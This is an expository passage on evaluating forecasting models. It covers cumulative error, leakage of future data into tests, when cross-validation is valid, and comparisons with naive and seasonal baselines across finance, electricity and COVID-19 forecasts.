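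For an annual budget, what matters is the error in the total. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, forecasts Portuguese public spending on IT services a year ahead, using data from 2012 to 2024. The study compares ten models on daily, weekly, fortnightly, monthly, quarterly and annual data, and averages the results over eight tests. Its cumulative measure is

total percentage error = 100 × |sum of forecasts − sum of outcomes| / (sum of outcomes).

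On daily data, the naive forecast had an R-squared of 0.78 in training and −1.12 in the test, and missed the annual total by 24 per cent. Much of the drop in R-squared must come from a change of task, though Moreira treats the result as a sign that a good fit in training can be an illusion. The test forecast repeats one value for 365 days. A constant forecast cannot have a positive R-squared against the period's own mean, so the training figure must come from forecasts that were updated with new values.

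Multiplying each daily model's MAE by 365 shows how far its errors cancelled out over the year:

| Model on daily data | Test R-squared | Sum of absolute errors (millions of euros) | Error in annual total (millions of euros) | Share not cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | −151 | 1,719 | 1,707 | 99% |
| ARIMAX | −0.39 | 166 | 131 | 79% |
| Naive forecast | −1.12 | 186 | 83 | 45% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.66 | 68 | 17 | 25% |

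Holt-Winters, which extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, drifted so far that almost all its errors had the same sign. ARIMAX, a regression on past values, past errors and an outside variable, had a lower MAE than the naive forecast but a larger error in the annual total. The naive forecast was therefore better than ARIMAX for setting a budget, although neither was good.

Moreira goes further and argues that RMSE and MAE hide cumulative error, partly because Holt-Winters had a lower RMSE on daily data than on monthly data. But that compares error per day with error per month. The daily forecasts had an MAE of 4.7 million euros, nearly all in one direction, which adds up to about 143 million a month. The monthly forecasts had an MAE of 10 million. MAE would also have shown the problem if both errors had been expressed per month.

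The study covers only one spending series, does not test whether the differences between models are statistically significant, and uses a single random seed for its neural networks. The LSTM's good result on daily data is especially uncertain because the same type of model had a negative R-squared on weekly, fortnightly, monthly and quarterly data.

### Matching the diagnostic to the use

| Use of the forecast | Useful check besides the average error |
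|---|---|
| Ordering stock for the next day | Skill on changes, and autocorrelation of one-step errors |
| Setting an annual budget | Error in the total, and average signed error at each horizon |
| Warning of storms or sudden drops in wind power | Misses, false alarms, and how early or late each warning is |
| Trading on the direction of prices | Accuracy above the base rate, and profit after costs |
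| Supplying realistic weather to another model | Ratio of forecast to outcome variation, which should be near 1 |
| Scheduling a battery | Order of prices within the day, and profit |

For a battery operator, the order of prices matters more than their level, because the operator wants to charge in cheap hours and discharge in expensive ones. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) measures this order with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of prices that the forecast puts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In a simulation of the German intraday market, trading on forecasts with a tau above 0.9 earned at least 99 per cent of the revenue possible with perfect foresight. Cutting the MAE from 2.75 to 1.30 euros per megawatt-hour added only half a percentage point. Trading on the previous day's prices earned 33 per cent.

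But the MAE ranked all five forecasts in the same order as revenue, so it would have led to the same choice. An error in the overall price level can also matter. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) models a battery that loses 10 per cent of the energy when charging and again when discharging, and trades only if the expected gain exceeds a threshold. If every price forecast is 20 euros too high, the best pair of hours stays the same, but the expected gain falls by about 4 euros, which may be enough to cancel a trade.

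Other studies of battery trading differ on how closely accuracy is linked to profit. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) finds that the model with the lowest error does not always yield the highest profit, and that the ranking by profit depends on how much risk the trader accepts. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), lower errors went with higher profits, but forecasts that changed a lot between updates could be costly because traders had to reverse earlier decisions. When the trading rule is known, forecasters can measure profit directly by simulating the rule with each forecast and with a naive one.

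## How does information from the future leak into a test?

A simulated trading profit, like any other score, is meaningful only if the forecasts used no information from after their forecast origins. Leakage is the use of such information in building or testing a forecaster. It occurs in all kinds of machine learning, but it happens more easily with sequential data. A hospital can test a model on randomly chosen patients because other patients' records reveal little about them. But if an energy company tests a model on randomly chosen hours, the training data contain most of the hours just before and after each test hour, and when the autocorrelation is 0.99, those neighboring hours predict its value closely.

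The same observation also has several roles. Monday's load is the outcome of one forecast, an input to the next, and part of the training data once the developers retrain the model. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this makes training and testing code hard to separate, so outsiders often have to trust that the software handles the separation correctly.

### Random splits

Many forecasting models learn from windows, which are short stretches of a series paired with the value that follows. Windows of length L that start s steps apart share (L − s)/L of their values, so 30-day windows that start one day apart share 29 of their 30 days. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives this formula and applies it to a classification task with windows of 700 readings that start one reading apart and overlap by 99.86 per cent. When such windows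 are split randomly, most test windows have near-copies in the training set. Increasing the step from 2 to 100 readings lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.256, though part of that drop came from having fewer training windows.

No model can beat the naive forecast on a random walk, but near-copies of a test window in the training data can make a model seem to. Suppose a test window covers days 1 to 7 and its target is day 8. The training set contains the window for days 0 to 6, whose target is day 7, and the window for days 2 to 8, whose target is day 9. A model that finds these two similar windows and averages their targets predicts that day 8 will be halfway between days 7 and 9. If the series moves by a on day 8 and by b on day 9, the error is (a − b)/2, and its average square is half the average squared step. The average squared step is the naive forecast's mean squared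 error, so the model seems to halve that error.

*Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* measures the effect of leakage for blood glucose forecasts by comparing two ways of testing. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data at random into k parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The second method runs five successive tests, each using a model trained only on data from before the test period.

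| Model | R-squared, random folds | R-squared, time order |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.957 | 0.720 |
| XGBoost | 0.944 | 0.686 |
| LightGBM | 0.938 | 0.710 |
| Random forest | 0.922 | 0.717 |
| Gradient boosting (GBM) | 0.886 | 0.737 |
| AdaBoost | 0.796 | 0.678 |

The random folds also give a misleading ranking. XGBoost falls from second place to fifth, while GBM rises from fifth to first.

The reversal was more extreme on a Canadian icebreaker. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) used about 3.88 million one-second records to estimate the ship's fuel use from data such as its speed. The models estimated fuel use at the same moment rather than forecasting it, but the records are just as autocorrelated. A random forest had an R-squared of 0.99 with a random split and −0.36 with a chronological one, and XGBoost went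 from 0.98 to −0.10. Simple linear models improved under the chronological split, and even a physics formula beat every tuned tree-based model that used the same inputs. An earlier study of an oil tanker reported an R-squared of 0.9977 from random splits of less than five days of one-second records.

Leakage is not the only cause of such a gap. Conditions may have changed by the test period, the training set may be smaller, and R-squared also depends on the variance of the test period. *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, a study of a water-treatment plant, reports that R-squared fell from above 0.83 to 0.04 for flow and 0.12 for conductivity, and warns that the fall has no single cause. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for training-set size by shuffling the data while keeping the training sets as small as in the time-ordered test. With that control,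 random and time-ordered tests agreed on exchange-rate data. The time-ordered score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to use the forecasts, because changing conditions will affect the forecaster in use too.

When a series is very short, leakage can make a useless model look excellent. *Longitudinal Trends in Noncommunicable Disease Risk Factors and Premature Mortality* uses only 22 yearly values. When its models predicted each year from all the others, the best R-squared was 0.98. When they predicted later years from earlier ones, every model had a negative R-squared, and the best model's RMSE rose from 0.31 to 1.17 percentage points.

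Some developers build the windows first and split the data afterwards. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) tested both orders with an LSTM on four years of daily temperatures. In ten-fold cross-validation with unshuffled blocks, building the windows first lowered the RMSE by 3.7 per cent one day ahead and by 20.5 per cent three days ahead. With a chronological split, the difference never exceeded 5 per cent, as expected, since only the windows near a boundary can straddle it. The exact figures are uncertain. Two days ahead, the difference was 0.40 degrees, but the leak-free results had a standard deviation of 0.47 degrees between runs.

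### Scaling, smoothing and decomposition

If a developer applies min-max scaling to a whole record before splitting it, the value 1 marks the highest price in the entire record, including the test period. When the scaled price is 1, the next price cannot be higher. If the scaled price has never been above 0.4, it must later rise to 1. A model that learns from many shares scaled this way can pick up both rules, which no trader could have used.

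Fitting the scaler on the training data alone prevents this, but information can still leak in other ways. *Stock health analysis and forecasting using risk-adjusted metrics* takes this precaution with its inputs but reports results from a random split.

Smoothing can reveal the next value exactly. Suppose a shop sold 100 loaves yesterday and 104 today. One of the model's inputs is a centred three-day average, which covers yesterday, today and tomorrow. If today's average is 103, tomorrow's sales must be 3 × 103 − 100 − 104 = 105.

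Signal decomposition is a more elaborate source of the same leak. It splits a series into components, such as a slow trend and several faster oscillations, which a model then uses as inputs. Most methods compute a component's value at a given moment from data before and after that moment. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) reports that adding a single new observation significantly changes the components, and that many published studies nonetheless decompose the entire series before splitting it into training and test data.

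Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, ran the same models with both procedures on six series of weather and ocean data. For hourly wind speed, a plain LSTM had an R-squared of 0.860 and the naive forecast had 0.849. Adding components changed the LSTM's result as follows:

| Decomposition method | R-squared, whole record decomposed | R-squared, past values only |
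|---|---|---|
| Empirical mode decomposition | 0.970 | 0.821 |
| Wavelet transform | 0.990 | 0.837 |
| Singular spectrum analysis | 0.9996 | 0.835 |

Without the leak, all three versions were less accurate than the naive forecast. Leak-free decomposition made the LSTM worse on all six datasets. R-squared is poor at detecting this kind of leak in strongly autocorrelated data. For air pressure, the leaked singular spectrum components raised R-squared only from 0.9995 to 0.9999, but reduced the mean squared error by 99 per cent.

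*Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* makes a similar comparison for a wind farm in Sichuan. Its main method decomposes the training, validation and test periods separately. As a control, the study also decomposed the full 91 days together and retrained the same network with the same five random seeds. Decomposing the periods together reduced the normalised MAE from 2.69 to 1.95 per cent at 15 minutes, from 5.26 to 2.72 per cent at one hour, and from 8.80 to 7.07 per cent at four hours. The average reduction was 29.9 per cent.

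Decomposing the periods separately still leaves a leak within the 33-day test period, because early components depend on later values. When the researchers decomposed the test data in three-day pieces, the error rose by 0.15 percentage points, and with one-day pieces it rose by 0.95. They treat the 0.95-point increase as an upper bound on the remaining leak, since short pieces also make the decomposition cruder. This bound is doubtful because, for most forecasts, even a one-day piece extends beyond the forecast origin, so some of the leak remains. The researchers describe their published scores as a best case that still needs to be tested with past data only.

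### Features, late inputs and related series

Summary features, such as averages, leak future information if a developer computes them over the whole series. Suppose a shop sells 100 loaves a day for the 300 days of training and 200 a day for the 100 days of the test. The average over all 400 days is 125, so using it as an input during training gives the model information about the later rise in sales. Selecting inputs can also leak information if the choice depends on their correlation with outcomes in the test period.

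Other inputs are legitimate but become available only after the forecast is made. Xebia's *spotting leakage before it wrecks your backtest* distinguishes the time a value refers to from the time it became known. A country's first-quarter economic output covers January to March, but the statistics office publishes a first estimate weeks later and may revise it for years. A forecast made on 1 April could not have used any of these figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for point-in-time data, meaning the figures as they stood at each forecast origin.

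The same problem arises within a single day. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole day. It cannot run until midnight, so for people who work nine to five it is in effect a same-day model. In the icebreaker study, 89 to 90 per cent of estimates were within 15 per cent of actual fuel use with the ship's speed through the water as an input, compared with 83 per cent with speed over the ground, the only speed available before departure.

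A model trained on many series can also learn about the future of one series from another. If one shop's training data run to June 2020 and another shop's test starts in March 2020, the model can learn from the first shop's sales how the pandemic changed demand. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this a risk mainly in competitions such as M3 and M4, whose series did not cover the same dates. Pretrained forecasters can have a similar problem if they were trained on the test data.

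### Repeated use of the test period

Even a correctly separated test period loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Consider a model with no ability to predict the direction of prices, tested on 250 days when rises and falls are equally likely. Its directional accuracy will be 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. If a developer tries 20 such models and reports the best, the expected accuracy is about 56 per cent, and with 100 models it is about 58 per cent. (These figures assume that the models' results are independent. Versions of one model tend to make similar forecasts, so the inflation is then smaller.)

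*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion. A typical sign is a test score that improves from one version of the analysis to the next without a matching gain on independent data. Developers can avoid it by making their choices on a validation period before the test period. If they have already used the test data to make those choices, they need new test data.

### Splitting by time

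A chronological split removes the near-copies that a random split creates. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends making the final test period a full year, so that it includes every season, and using it only once. Only the targets need to lie in the test period. The first test windows can contain earlier values without causing a leak, because a forecaster would have had those values at the origin. In *DPAL* (2026), a study of financial series, the first windows include the 60 observations before the test period.

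For horizons longer than one step, the split also needs a gap between the training data and the first test target. A seven-day-ahead forecast for 8 January is made on 1 January. If the training data include outcomes up to 7 January, the model was trained on six days of outcomes that were still in the future when the forecast was made. For a horizon of h steps, developers should therefore leave out the h − 1 outcomes just before the first test target.

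Cross-validation requires a gap on both sides of the test data because it trains on later observations as well as earlier ones. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests on one observation at a time and removes the l observations before and after it from the training data. A wider gap makes the training and test data more independent but leaves less data to train on.

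For rolling-origin evaluations, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest an expanding training window when the series is short, while a fixed-length window can help when old data no longer resemble the present. Developers can also start with an expanding window and switch to a fixed length once they have enough data.

All preprocessing for a forecast has to use only data up to the forecast's origin. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) applies this rule to scaling, decomposition and model selection. *VMDNet* (2025) decomposes each input window separately, so the components contain nothing from after the window. Interpolating across a gap in the readings uses a later value, so *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) fills gaps from past values only. These steps take more computing time than preprocessing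 the whole series once.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

The rule against random splits has an exception. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary k-fold cross-validation works for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, if the models' errors are uncorrelated. In the paper's experiments, it performed better than a test on the final part of the series, partly because it uses every observation for both training and testing.

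If a model includes all the relevant past values, each outcome is the best forecast plus an unpredictable shock. In a long series, a simple model estimates its few coefficients from all the training data, so the windows around a test outcome give it almost no information about that outcome's shock. The model that averaged the targets of two neighbouring windows does not meet this condition. When one day is left out at a time, its errors on successive days have a correlation of −0.5.

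Developers can check the condition with the Ljung-Box test. *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman's guide to an R function, advises against using the cross-validated errors if the test finds autocorrelation. The exception also doesn't cover forecasts several steps ahead, whose errors overlap, or models with outside inputs such as temperature.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Let μ be the best possible forecast of an outcome, e the shock, and m the forecast of a model trained without that outcome. The expected squared error in cross-validation is then the average of

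e² + (μ − m)² − 2me.

Cross-validation is unbiased only if the last term averages zero. But later training windows include the left-out outcome among their inputs, so m can depend on e. In the extreme case of the look-up model on the random walk, the three terms average s², s²/2 and −s², where s² is the average squared step. They add up to s²/2, which is impossibly low. Lusompa proves that the bias generally exists and that it disappears as the series gets longer, but does not estimate how large it is for typical models.

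*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error. It applied each method to the first 70 per cent of a series and checked the estimate against the model's actual RMSE on the rest. On 31 stationary real series, ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated chronological splits at randomly chosen dates. On 31 non-stationary real series, the chronological splits ranked best and cross-validation was among the worst methods. Over all 62 series, the cross-validation methods tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it.

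Cerqueira and colleagues also used purely autoregressive models, so stationarity, rather than the type of model, explains why their results differ from those of Bergmeir and colleagues. If a series behaves the same way throughout, it matters little whether the training data come from before or after the test data. If its level or variability changes, random folds put examples of every phase in the training data, so the test never measures how the model handles a new phase. Cross-validation is therefore reasonable for tuning an autoregressive model on a short, stationary series. A time-ordered test is safer for the final score, and on the stationary series repeated chronological splits ranked almost as well as cross-validation.

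### Checking a published result

Several signs of leakage are visible in the text, tables and charts of a paper:

- The paper mentions shuffling, a random 80/20 split or k-fold cross-validation, or gives no dates for the test period.
- The decomposed components are as long as the whole series. Jiang and colleagues found this in a rainfall study whose components had 660 points, the first 495 for training and the other 165 for testing.
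- The error is implausibly small. The leaked wind-speed model with an R-squared of 0.9996 had an RMSE of about 0.06 metres per second, compared with 1.29 for the naive forecast. An ordinary anemometer has a larger measurement error than that.
- The error does not grow with the horizon. In the leaky cross-validation of Albelali and Ahmed, the RMSE was 1.86 degrees one day ahead and only 1.68 two days ahead.
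- An input has a publication date later than the forecast origin, or the paper uses revised figures.
- The authors compared many models or settings on the test period and report the best one.

If the code is available, a reader can replace every value after a forecast origin with arbitrary numbers and rerun everything, including preprocessing and training. The forecast from that origin should not change, apart from any randomness in training. Xebia recommends automating a leakage test so it can run whenever the code changes. A reader can also run the whole procedure on several simulated random walks. If it consistently beats the naive forecast on them, it is using information from the future.

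## What happens when forecasting models are scored beside a naive forecast?

A useless model can score impressively even on a test without data leaks, so the next step is to run the naive forecast on the same test data. Researchers have done this for share indices, exchange rates, electricity demand and epidemics. Elaborate models rarely beat the naive forecast on daily share prices and exchange rates, but they often do on series with a recurring pattern, sometimes by a wide margin.

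### Forecasts of the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz forecast the S&P 500's next-day close with data from January 2006 to July 2025. They used the first 80 per cent of the data, up to about September 2021, to train the models and choose their settings, and the remaining 966 trading days to test them. The models had nine inputs: the latest close, five economic and market indicators such as the unemployment rate, and three technical indicators calculated from past prices.

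The study compares five linear regressions with 24 neural networks. Half of the networks are plain recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. The other half are LSTMs, a kind of RNN with gates that control what stays in the memory. Because training starts from random weights, Sitaula and Opitz trained each network configuration 30 times, 720 runs in all, and averaged the scores. These are the configurations they chose to represent each family:

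| Model | RMSE (index points) | Standard deviation of RMSE between runs | MAPE | Correlation | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 53.16 | none | 0.817% | 0.9973 | 0.9946 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 | 0.837% | 0.9972 | 0.9944 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 | 0.843% | 0.9972 | 0.9944 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 | 0.847% | 0.9971 | 0.9942 |
| Lasso (linear) | 54.63 | none | 0.864% | 0.9971 | 0.9942 |
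| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 | 0.881% | 0.9970 | 0.9940 |

No configuration had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast, and none had a lower average MAPE. (One sentence in the paper gives the three-layer RNN an RMSE of 54.62, but the tables and the conclusion give 53.97.)

The squared correlation hardly separates the models. The worst network had an average RMSE of 58.79, about 11 per cent above the naive forecast's, but its squared correlation was still 0.9934. Using the approximation 1 − 6/n derived earlier, the naive forecast would have an R-squared of about 0.994 on a random walk of 966 steps, so we should expect values this high from any forecast that stays near the last close.

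Sitaula and Opitz suggest that the linear models do worse than the naive forecast because they have to estimate coefficients for inputs that contain little information about the next day. Small errors in these estimates add noise to the forecast, which the naive forecast avoids because it has nothing to estimate.

The design may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. They had to predict the level of the index, which stood at about 4,500 when the test began and later passed 6,000, far above anything in the training data. A network that predicts the change since the last close can match the naive forecast by predicting zero, but one that predicts the level must learn to copy its latest input, even at levels it has never seen. Sitaula and Opitz recommend returns, volatility or direction as targets for future work. They also tested only one index, at one horizon and over one test period,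 and left out attention-based networks such as transformers.

### What the significance tests leave open

A gap of less than one index point could be due to chance. To check this, Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts from ten runs of the one-layer LSTM, did the same for the three-layer RNN, and compared each average with the naive forecast. They used the Diebold-Mariano test, which assesses whether the average difference in squared error could plausibly be zero. The LSTM average had an RMSE of 53.90 (p = 0.178) and the RNN average had an RMSE of 53.71 (p = 0.250). Neither difference from the naive forecast is significant at the 5 per cent level.

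The 966 days of data are too few to distinguish the networks' accuracy from the naive forecast's, so these p-values do not show that the two are equally accurate. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large the difference could be. For the LSTM average, the mean squared error was 79.5 above the naive forecast's and the test statistic was 1.35, which gives a standard error of about 59 and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −36 to +195. The naive forecast's mean squared error was about 2,826, so the LSTM average could be anywhere from 1.3 per cent better to 6.9 per cent worse. The same calculation for the RNN average gives a range from 1.5 per cent better to 5.6 per cent worse.

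The results therefore rule out a large improvement by these two networks during this period, but not a 1 per cent reduction in squared error, which might be enough for a trader to profit.

### Denoised targets, missing baselines and best runs

Other papers report much better forecasts of the same index. Sitaula and Opitz trace the difference to three common practices.

Some researchers use a wavelet transform to remove noise from the price series before training. If they also denoise the test data, the target becomes easier to predict, as with the smoothed targets described earlier. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers RMSE by 10 to 20 index points.

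Many papers also compare networks only with one another and leave out the naive forecast, so their results don't show whether the best network beats it.

Reporting only the best of many runs is a subtler way to overstate a model's quality. The naive forecast gives the same result every time, whereas a network's result varies with its random starting weights. The one-layer LSTM in the table had an average RMSE of 54.06, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 should be about two standard deviations below the average, at roughly 52.9. A paper that reported only that run could truthfully claim to have beaten the naive forecast, although a typical run loses to it. Something similar happened with the one-layer RNNs. The best of their 180 runs had an RMSE of 52.99, while the averages of the six configurations ranged from 56.16 to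 58.79.

Picking a run by its test score is another form of the test-set erosion described earlier. Developers can instead average the forecasts of all runs. Averaging the forecasts of ten runs lowered the RMSE by 0.16 points for the LSTM and 0.26 points for the RNN, compared with the average single run.

Researchers can also choose their datasets selectively. Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) found in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* that testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong algorithm as best by about 40 per cent.

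According to Sitaula and Opitz, the three practices together can lower the reported average RMSE from about 55 points to 34, which looks like an improvement of 30 to 40 per cent on the naive forecast. This is an estimate, since the paper includes no experiment that scores the models against a denoised test target. The paper attributes 1 to 3 points of the reduction to picking the best run and none to leaving out the baseline. Denoising would have to supply the other 18 to 20 points, which is the upper end of the range given for it.

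A fall of that size is plausible, though, if the target is the average of today's and tomorrow's close rather than tomorrow's close alone. Because today's close is already known, a naive forecast that repeats it misses the average by only half the daily change, and its RMSE drops from 53 to 27. Scoring the naive forecast on the same target as the model would therefore show whether the model's apparent improvement came from the smoothing.

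### Earlier and wider tests in finance

Economists have known for decades that the naive forecast is hard to beat in currency markets. Kilic, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, credits Meese and Rogoff with the landmark result. In 1983 they showed that exchange-rate models based on economic fundamentals consistently did worse than a random walk without drift, which gives the naive forecast.

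In *High-performance stock index trading*, Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis (2019) compared their LSTM with an S&P 500 model that Baek and Kim had published a year earlier. Baek and Kim reported a MAPE of 1.08 per cent for January 2008 to July 2017. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis noted that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's price, had a MAPE of 0.83 per cent over the same period. The published model's error was about 30 per cent larger. The LSTM in the 2019 paper also had a slightly higher MAPE than the naive forecast, at 0.66 per cent against 0.64 per cent for 2010 to 2018.

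Their MAE figures for the same period, 11.07 for the LSTM and 20.02 for the naive forecast, seem to contradict this but probably cannot be compared. Dividing each MAE by its matching MAPE gives a rough average level of the index, about 1,700 for the LSTM and 3,100 for the naive forecast. The two errors therefore probably come from different versions of the index, perhaps one with dividends and one without.

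Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis did not consider the tie in MAPE a failure. A forecast of no change gives a trader no signal to buy or sell, so two forecasters with equal errors can differ greatly in profit. Their trading rule, applied to the LSTM's forecasts, returned 340 per cent on the S&P 500 before costs, compared with 136 per cent for buying and holding, though with larger swings in value. When they simply bought on every predicted rise and sold on every predicted fall, the same LSTM returned only 84 per cent. Much of the profit therefore depended on the trading rule, whose natural baseline is buying and holding.

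*Mind the Naive Forecast!* (Beck, Dovern and Vogl, 2025) compared eight forecasting methods with a naive forecast. The methods ranged from established statistical models such as exponential smoothing to LSTMs, transformers and boosted decision trees. None consistently beat the naive forecast on two popular datasets of exchange rates and share prices, but many beat it by a statistically significant margin on price indices for the wider economy, which are more predictable.

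The machine-learning models lost more accuracy than the statistical models on the volatile series. This fits Moosa's earlier finding, cited in *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024), that as a financial series becomes more volatile, the RMSE of forecasting models rises faster than that of the naive forecast. Beck and colleagues conclude that comparing complex models with one another on such data means little. If every model does worse than the naive forecast, the best of them may simply be the one whose forecasts stay closest to the last value.

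A larger comparison found the same contrast within finance. The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) summarises tests of about a dozen methods on 25 datasets. The methods used only the past of each series. The baseline is the historical average for R-squared and the naive forecast for MASE. The figures are medians:

| Data | MASE, historical average | MASE, classical statistics | MASE, deep learning | R-squared, classical statistics | R-squared, deep learning |
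|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis spreads (5 datasets) | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Returns (12 datasets) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Bank indicators and others (8 datasets) | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Basis spreads are gaps between the prices of closely related financial instruments, and they tend to widen when funding is scarce. Funding pressure recurs around the end of each quarter, so the models have a pattern to learn.

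On returns, every method has a median MASE below 1, but no family of methods improves on the historical average. The naive forecast is a weak baseline for a series without autocorrelation. If returns are independent and normally distributed, always forecasting their mean gives a MASE of about 0.71 without any skill.

### Electricity and wind

Household electricity use follows daily and weekly routines, so the seasonal naive forecast is a suitable baseline. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the best forecaster was the pretrained model Chronos-2, whose one-day-ahead error was 25.4 per cent lower than the baseline's. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for forecasting, improved on the baseline by about 20 per cent at its best horizon and 12 per cent at its worst. Deep networks that also used weather data showed no large improvement at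 any horizon.

Trained models did much worse in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026). For each of 30 cases, the study used a validation period to choose between ridge regression (a linear method) and LightGBM (which combines many decision trees). The chosen model had a lower MAE than the selected seasonal baseline in only 7 cases one day ahead and 4 cases one week ahead. According to the study, these results should not be generalised to all well-trained local models. They do show that a trained model may not beat the seasonal naive forecast even when the data have a strong daily or weekly pattern, because that forecast already contains the pattern. To do better, a model has to predict departures from the pattern, such as the effect of a heatwave or a public holiday.

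In an extreme case, 99.4 per cent of one Portuguese electricity meter's hourly values for 2014 exactly matched the value a week earlier in the published data. Repeating last week's value gives an MAE at or near zero, so a model with a tiny error can appear thousands of per cent worse. The study reports this meter separately and does not treat its ratios as typical.

In the hourly wind speed tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, the plain LSTM's squared error was only about 7 per cent lower than the naive forecast's.

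### Epidemics

COVID-19 forecasts offer unusually clean evidence because teams sent them to a shared US hub before the outcomes existed, so nobody could train on the test period or pick the best run afterwards. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. The baseline used the latest week's count as its central forecast for all four weeks. The paper used the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range of outcomes.

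Of 22 teams' models, seven (about a third) beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 (half) beat it for the country as a whole. Neither count is a majority, although according to the abstract most case forecasts outperformed the baseline. Combining the teams' forecasts worked better than most single models. The hub's four-week combination was one of two sets of forecasts that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory studied.

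The forecasts were worst when cases were rising or falling quickly, when officials most needed them. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95 per cent prediction intervals. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that in September 2021 the hub removed case forecasts beyond one week from its main combination because they were unreliable. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts that December.

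Epidemic forecasters can exploit the fact that cases often grow by a similar percentage from week to week, but extrapolating that growth can produce large errors near a peak. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a week, growing by 20 per cent a week. If the growth continues, weekly cases will reach about 2,070 in four weeks, and the naive forecast of 1,000 will be 1,070 too low. If cases instead fall by 20 per cent a week, they will drop to about 410. The naive forecast will then be 590 too high, and the extrapolation will be 1,660 too high. A model has to anticipate the turn, or at least allow for it, to beat the naive forecast over a whole wave.

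### Why some series are easier to beat

The naive forecast is hard to beat when the next change in a series is nearly unpredictable. This is roughly true of share prices and exchange rates because people trade on their expectations. If traders expect a price to rise tomorrow, they buy today, which pushes the price up today instead. Household energy use stays more predictable because people don't change their evening routines in response to a utility's forecast.

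A predictable pattern helps a model beat a baseline only if the baseline leaves it out. The price indices of Beck and colleagues illustrate how easy a naive forecast can be to beat. Suppose an index rises by 0.3 points a month on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around that. The naive forecast has an RMSE of about 0.32 because it ignores the rise. Adding the average rise, a single estimated number, to the last value cuts the RMSE by more than two thirds, to 0.1. A neural network that halves the naive forecast's error on such an index still has an RMSE of about 0.16, much worse than this simple adjustment.

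Predictability also varies within a series. *Beyond Model Ranking* proposes estimating how predictable each forecasting example is before judging a model on it. On artificial and real data, these estimates closely matched models' later errors, and difficulty changed over time and between variables. An average score can therefore hide that a model beats the naive forecast in quiet weeks and loses to it in a crisis, or the reverse.

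## Which baselines and relative scores should be reported?

A relative score divides a forecaster's error by the error of a baseline. A weak baseline can make a forecaster look better than it is, as happens with R-squared, a skill score whose baseline is the test mean. In most tests, the clearest figure is the relative MAE or RMSE against the most accurate simple method, with both errors measured on the same test data. MASE, the best-known alternative, uses the baseline's error on the training data, which helps when the test is short but makes the result harder to interpret.

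### Which baseline suits which series

| Behaviour of the series | Baseline | Forecast h steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a random walk, such as a share price | Naive | Last value |
| Daily, weekly or yearly pattern | Seasonal naive | Value from the same point of the last season |
| Stable level and little autocorrelation, such as share returns | Mean | Average of the training data |
| Steady trend | Drift | Last value + h × average step in the training data |

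The average step is the last training value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The drift forecast therefore extends the straight line between those two values.

Many series have more than one of these features. Airline traffic has both seasonality and a trend, so the seasonal naive forecast in the AirPassengers example improved a lot once it included last year's growth. If it isn't clear which simple method is best, developers can compare several on a validation period and use the best one in the test.

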